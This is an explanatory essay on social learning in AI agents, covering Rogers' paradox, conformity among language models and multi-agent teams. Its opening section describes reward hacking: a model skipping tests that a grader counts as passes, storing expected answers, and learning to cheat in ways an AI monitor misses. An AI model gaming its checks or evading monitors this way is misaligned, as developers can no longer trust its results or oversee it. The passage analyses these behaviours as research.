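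But a model can still score highly without solving the task in the intended way, which Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) define as reward hacking in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*. They note that recent frontier models still do this. When the grader is a program, reward hacking often requires no social modeling.

Suppose a developer asks a model for a program that calculates average rainfall, then tests the program on three sets of readings. During training, the model might happen to mark the hardest test to be skipped. If the grader counts a skipped test as a success, the reward goes up, and training makes skipping more common. The model doesn't need to know that anyone wrote the tests or wanted them to run. The seekers in hide-and-seek learned to surf on boxes in a similar way, by exploiting an error in the simulated physics.

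Højmark and colleagues point out that a model can learn a narrow trick like this without any general tendency to seek reward. Their method should distinguish the two. A model that skips tests out of habit would keep skipping them even if it came to believe that the grader punishes this, while a reward-seeker would stop.

| Grader | How a model could score well without doing the task | Does this require social modeling? |
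|---|---|---|
| Person or AI judge | give a false but convincing explanation | often, though a fixed style may be enough |
| Software tests | skip the tests or store the expected answers | no |
| Proof checker | prove an easier statement than the developer meant | no |
| Rain gauge | pour water into it | no |

A measurement, such as the gauge's reading, is only as reliable as its protection from tampering by the agent. Tampering with the gauge requires modeling the physical world, so this kind of cheating would not shift a model's abilities toward modeling other agents.

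Attempts to stop cheating can bring back the social incentive. A developer who discovers that a model skips tests might add an AI monitor that reads its work and penalizes anything suspicious. Hu and colleagues warn that this can teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't detect. The model then benefits from predicting what the monitor will notice, which it had no reason to do when tests were the only grader. Their method instead confines what the model learns from detected cheating to a set of parameters that they remove afterward. It worked in small models with simple monitors.

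For the harvest reports, the developer could wait for the season to end and compare each forecast with the rain that fell. This would remove the incentive to persuade, but each reward would take months to arrive, while clients could rate the same report within minutes. To find out what it loses by using the faster ratings, the developer could run the two-copy test for displacement, training one copy of the model on clients' ratings and the other on past seasons with known rainfall.

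## Learning about the world through other agents

Modeling other minds competed with forecasting the harvest when clients rated the harvest reports, but other agents can also be a source of knowledge about the harvest. A grain trader rarely measures rainfall itself. It relies on weather services, crop reports and what farmers do, and it learns more from these sources if it can tell which are well informed.

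Every way of learning from others requires some social modeling. To imitate a farmer who plants early, a newcomer has to judge whether early planting causes that farmer's good harvests. A student has to work out what a teacher is trying to point out. Someone who hears about a drought has to consider whether the speaker has seen the fields and whether they have any reason to lie. Division of labor works only if people know which specialist to ask.

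Humphrey saw society as a place to learn practical skills, so he would expect social and physical knowledge to grow together. Agents often have an incentive to learn what others know, but someone has to learn it from the world first.

### Rogers' paradox

In *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (1988), the anthropologist Alan Rogers studied this problem with an invented species, the snerdwump, that lives in a changing environment. Some snerdwumps give up some fitness to find out for themselves which behavior works. The others copy a random member of the previous generation.

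Suppose the correct behavior is worth 10 points and an individual loses 4 points by finding it alone, so a learner earns 6. In each generation, the environment has a 20% chance of changing, which makes the old behavior worthless. If only one individual copies, it is certain to copy a learner, whose behavior was correct a generation ago and still is 80% of the time. The copier therefore earns 8 on average.

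Because copying pays better, it spreads. But copiers then increasingly copy other copiers, whose information may already be out of date. Let p be the share of the population that copies and x the probability that a copier's behavior is correct. The individual it copies was either a learner, who was certainly right, or another copier, who was right with probability x. So x = 0.8[(1−p) + px], which gives

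x = 0.8(1−p) / (1−0.8p)

| Share that copies | A copier earns | A learner earns | Population average | Share with the correct behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One individual | 8.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 100% |
| 37% | 7.2 | 6.0 | 6.4 | 89% |
| 62.5% | 6.0 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 75% |
| 90% | 2.9 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 36% |

Copying stops spreading when 62.5% of the population copies, at which point copiers and learners both earn 6. Copying limits itself because copiers depend on learners to examine the world. If everyone copied, the population's information would eventually become worthless.

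Copying also need not raise average success. Everyone ends up earning 6, the same as if copying had never appeared, a result researchers call Rogers' paradox. The average would be highest with about 37% copying, but copiers still earn more than learners at that point, so copying keeps spreading until the gain is gone.

The population also ends up knowing less. Only 75% of its members have the correct behavior, compared with 100% if they all learned for themselves. Average earnings hold up only because fewer members give up earnings to learn, so an observer who tracked only earnings would miss the decline in knowledge. This decline resembles displacement at the population level, although no individual loses an ability it had.

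### Ways out of the paradox

Rogers concluded that the benefits of human culture must come from something the model leaves out, not that culture is useless. *When does selection favor learning from the old?* makes the model's population more realistic by adding age groups, and finds that the paradox remains. It cites earlier theory that culture raises average success only if it makes individual learning easier or more accurate.

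One way to do this is to copy first and investigate only if the result is unsatisfactory, a strategy that Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda (2007) call critical social learning. Suppose everyone in the example does this and can recognize a failure without losing anything. The copied behavior works 80% of the time, and the other 20% of the time the agent loses 4 finding a better one. Everyone then earns an average of 10 − 0.2 × 4 = 9.2 and ends up with the correct behavior.

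Individuals can also be selective about whom they copy. Researchers have documented at least 26 strategies for learning from others, such as copying the majority or copying the successful, according to *Feature-based reward learning shapes human social learning strategies*. The paper argues that simple reward learning can explain key parts of this collection. If that is right, ordinary training could teach AI agents whom to copy, without developers building in a rule.

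*Why Copy Others?* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2010) describes a computer tournament that tested many such strategies. It offered €10,000 for the best way to learn in a world with 100 possible behaviors whose payoffs changed from time to time. In each round, an agent could try a new behavior, observe what others were doing or use a behavior it already knew. Agents earned payoffs only when they used a behavior they knew. Those that earned more had more offspring, which usually inherited their strategy.

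The best of the 104 entries learned almost entirely by copying, although most theory had predicted that a mixture of copying and independent learning would win. Copying did better even though it was prone to error and no faster than trying a new behavior, which gave accurate information. The winner also weighted information by how long ago it had acquired it.

Copying did well because agents often performed the best behavior they knew, so a copier got a behavior that another agent had already selected rather than the random one it would have got by experimenting. Rogers' copiers lacked this advantage because each individual they copied had only one behavior to show. Successful entries also concentrated their learning when average payoffs had dropped, which suggested that the world had changed.

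The tournament doesn't refute Rogers, because a strategy scored well by becoming common, not by making the population successful. Even agents that never experimented could come across new behaviors by copying something incorrectly.

People also copy selectively when they can see who is doing well. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* reports that half of all entries were almost identical to the current leader's code, and only 3.8% had at least 50% new lines. *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige* describes an online quiz with 225 participants. Those who copied more scored higher if they had information about others' success or prestige, but the evidence for a benefit was weaker without it. Most participants could probably have gained by copying more, since 155 copied on fewer than 10 of the 100 questions.

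### People who copy an AI system that copies people

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI system to the model. In its simulation, 1,000 people live in a world that has a 1% chance of changing at each step. They can copy another person, copy the AI system without penalty, or learn alone, which works about 63% of the time. After every step, the AI system takes on the average knowledge of the population, much as a language model learns from what people have written.

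In the long run, about 58% of the population knows the best behavior, the same share as if everyone had to learn alone. That share stayed the same when the researchers made copying other people harder or less reliable, both of which favor the AI system. They then tried several other changes.

| Change to the simulation | Effect on what the population knows |
|---|---|
| The AI system is unavailable whenever learning alone would probably work better | none, though people rely on it much less |
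| People judge each answer and learn alone if it seems wrong | better, but less so in a fast-changing world |
| The AI system rarely updates | worse, especially in a fast-changing world |
| The AI system investigates the world itself, cheaply and successfully | much better |
| The AI system investigates cheaply but is often wrong | worse, unless people judge its answers |

Judging the AI system's answers improves what the population knows, because people go back to learning directly from the world when the shared knowledge fails. Deciding when to ask the system can help the person who asks, but it doesn't improve the population's knowledge. An AI system that runs its own experiments also adds knowledge that no person had.

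Collins and colleagues also tested what happens if relying on AI weakens people's ability to learn for themselves. Each time a person copied the AI system, their chance of learning alone fell by a tenth, so seven uses would cut it by more than half. The population ended up knowing less than when people judged answers without losing skill. If people could also copy each other, with some penalty for doing so, they gradually switched to this and kept their knowledge high. This is the closest any of these models comes to displacement within an individual, but the researchers built in the loss of skill as an assumption.

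The simulated AI system has only the average person's knowledge. A real language model can pass on what specialists wrote, so copying it may be more like copying the tournament's well-chosen behaviors. The simulation is therefore probably too pessimistic about questions that some experts have already answered, though not about changes that nobody has noticed.

### Conformity among language models

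AI agents that work in groups can also copy each other, and recent experiments suggest that they are not very good at judging who knows what. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) gave 12 open-weight language models nine tasks, ranging from comparing the lengths of lines to science questions and logic puzzles. They showed each model the same wrong answer from seven peers and counted how often the model gave up the answer it had reached alone and adopted the wrong one.

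In some trials, they also told the model which group each peer belonged to. The groups were AI systems and humans, different families of models, or simply "blue" and "green". In other trials, they added a dissenter who gave the correct answer.

| Peers who give the wrong answer | Conformity with no dissenter | With a correct dissenter from the model's own group | With a correct dissenter from the other group |
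|---|---|---|---|
| No group named | 13.3% | | |
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

A peer's color, blue or green, has nothing to do with whether it knows the answer, so a good judge of knowledge would ignore it. Yet the models followed peers of the other color in only 4.2% of cases, less often than they followed any other kind of outsider. This reduced their errors only because the peers were always wrong. More worryingly, the last column shows that when an outsider gave the correct answer, models became more likely to side with their own group's mistake.

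In the classic experiments that Soffer and colleagues use for comparison, about 32% of people's answers followed a wrong majority, but a single correct ally reduced that to 5.5%. Language models conformed less often overall, but a dissenter helped them much less.

When the models reasoned before answering, conformity to unlabeled peers fell from 13.3% to 6.7%, and most of the group effects became too small to distinguish from chance. Agents that reason by default may therefore be less affected. The study doesn't cover the strongest commercial models.

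Following a majority can be the right choice. *From Process Loss to Assembly Bonus* (2026) separates cases where the majority's answer is better than the agent's own from cases where it is worse. In its group discussions, a single move toward the majority could turn a group's loss into a gain if the majority's answer was better, or a gain into a loss if it was worse. Assigning agents the roles of teacher and student made the discussions more rigid, though it did not simply make the teachers dominate.

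### The claim that intelligence grows socially

Some researchers expect social learning to drive AI progress. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an essay in *Science*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that the next large rise in intelligence will come from many people and AI systems working together, not from a single enormous mind. In their account, earlier rises came from larger groups, then language, then writing and institutions. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy, because the system as a whole was more capable than the scribe. Evans et al. want developers to put as much effort into institutions for AI agents, with defined roles and rules, as into the agents themselves.

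Their main evidence about AI comes from inside individual models. *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (Kim, Lai and colleagues, 2026) examined the text that reasoning models write before they answer. On 8,262 problems, DeepSeek-R1 asked and answered its own questions, changed viewpoint and reconciled conflicting views more often than DeepSeek-V3, a model from the same base without the reasoning training. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for text length.

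They then tried to show that this internal dialogue improves reasoning. They tested a small model derived from DeepSeek-R1 on the game Countdown, in which a player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4, for example, (30 − 25 + 3) × 4 makes 32. The model has an internal feature that is active when someone in a conversation says something like "Oh!". Strengthening this feature raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%, and weakening it lowered accuracy from 27.1% to 23.8%.

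In another experiment, they rewarded a small Qwen model for correct, properly formatted answers. Its accuracy rose from almost zero to about 58%, and it began to question and contradict itself more, though they didn't directly reward this. A copy first trained on written dialogues reached 38% after 40 steps of reward training, compared with 28% for a copy first trained on monologues. With a small Llama model, the corresponding scores were 40% and about 18% after 150 steps.

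If this interpretation is right, habits of conversation carry over usefully to arithmetic that involves no other agent, and pressure to solve formal problems can strengthen social habits.

A mostly favorable review, *a closer look at the societies of thought paper*, gives several reasons for caution. When researchers strengthen the feature, some unknown process could cause both the dialogue and the better reasoning. Models may also have learned that certain turns of phrase are useful, without representing different speakers. The review estimates that about 20% of the reasoning models' advantage comes through social behaviors. The Qwen copies trained on dialogue also ended at almost the same accuracy as those trained on monologue, so dialogue may mainly have sped up learning in that model.

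An internal debate also adds no new observations. It can catch a mistake in a calculation, but all the voices come from the same training, and none of them can check whether it has rained. In Rogers' terms, a society of thought contains no learners unless the model can also observe the world.

The essay by Evans and colleagues also makes a historical claim that is open to dispute, that primate intelligence grew with group size and not with the difficulty of the habitat. Chambers and colleagues found that diet predicted primate brain size more consistently than social life did. A blog post, *Superintelligence, collective stupidity, and the AI agents of the future*, objects that groups can be collectively stupid as well as intelligent, and nobody knows which effect would be stronger among AI agents. It also warns about researchers with a vested interest in the outcome, and Evans and both co-authors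 work with Google.

Direct tests of AI teams give mixed results. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 configurations, with the same computing budget for each. In financial analysis, which is easy to divide into parts, a team with a coordinator did 80.8% better than one agent. In a planning task where each step depends on earlier ones, every kind of team did 39% to 70% worse than one agent. Adding agents also tended to lower performance once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time.

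Kim, Gu and colleagues estimate that teams whose members worked independently amplified errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 4.4 for teams in which a coordinator checked the work. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) lists redundant outputs, limited diversity and the work of coordinating agents among the explanations for why adding agents stops helping.

The social account is plausible for tasks that agents can divide and check, but it is much weaker as a general law. It also doesn't establish that more social agents will know more about the physical world.

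### What keeps a population in contact with the world

Whether agents that learn from each other stay accurate depends on how much effort checking takes, how well original findings are rewarded, and how diverse their sources are. Small extensions of Rogers' example show how much the first two matter.

Suppose that testing whether a copied behavior still works is no longer free. Individuals can copy and test, copy without testing, or learn alone.

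| Cost of testing a copied behavior | What individuals do | Average earnings | Share with the correct behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | everyone tests | 9.2 | 100% |
| 1 | everyone tests | 8.2 | 100% |
| 2 | half test and half copy blindly | 6.7 | 83% |
| 2.4 or more | nobody gains by testing | 6.0 | 75% |

Someone who copies blindly while everyone else tests gets a payoff of 8, so some individuals leave testing to others once it lowers their payoff by more than 1.2. At 2.4, the original paradox returns. An easy test, such as running a program or reading a rain gauge, can keep a whole population of copiers accurate, but agents are more likely to copy blindly when claims are hard to test.

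Rewarding discovery helps because learners produce information that others use for free. If a sponsor pays every learner an extra 1, copying levels off at about 42% instead of 62.5%, and 87.5% of the population has the correct behavior. Average earnings are 6.4 even after subtracting the payments. Economic models predict that without such a reward, people will leave exploration to others, though *Social learning and exploration–exploitation dilemma in decision-making* describes the experimental evidence as mixed. A developer could give trading agents a similar incentive by paying more for an accurate forecast that no other agent has made.

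Diversity matters because agreement is informative only if the sources are at least partly independent. If 11 forecasters are each right 60% of the time and make independent errors, their majority is right about 75% of the time. If ten of them copy the eleventh, the majority is right only 60% of the time, even though the vote is unanimous. *Cultural diversity and wisdom of crowds are mutually beneficial and evolutionarily stable* shows how variety can survive in a model where people learn from each other. In the model, listeners prefer original opinions because these add more information, and people have a reason to offer something new because they benefit from being listened to.

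Agents built on the same model are likely to share errors, so a grain market might get more independent forecasts by using models from several companies. But the agents would also have to take each other's forecasts into account. In the conformity experiments, models adopted a wrong answer from another model family only 6.9% of the time, about half the rate for unlabeled peers. If they reject correct answers from other families just as readily, the market would lose much of the benefit of using different models.
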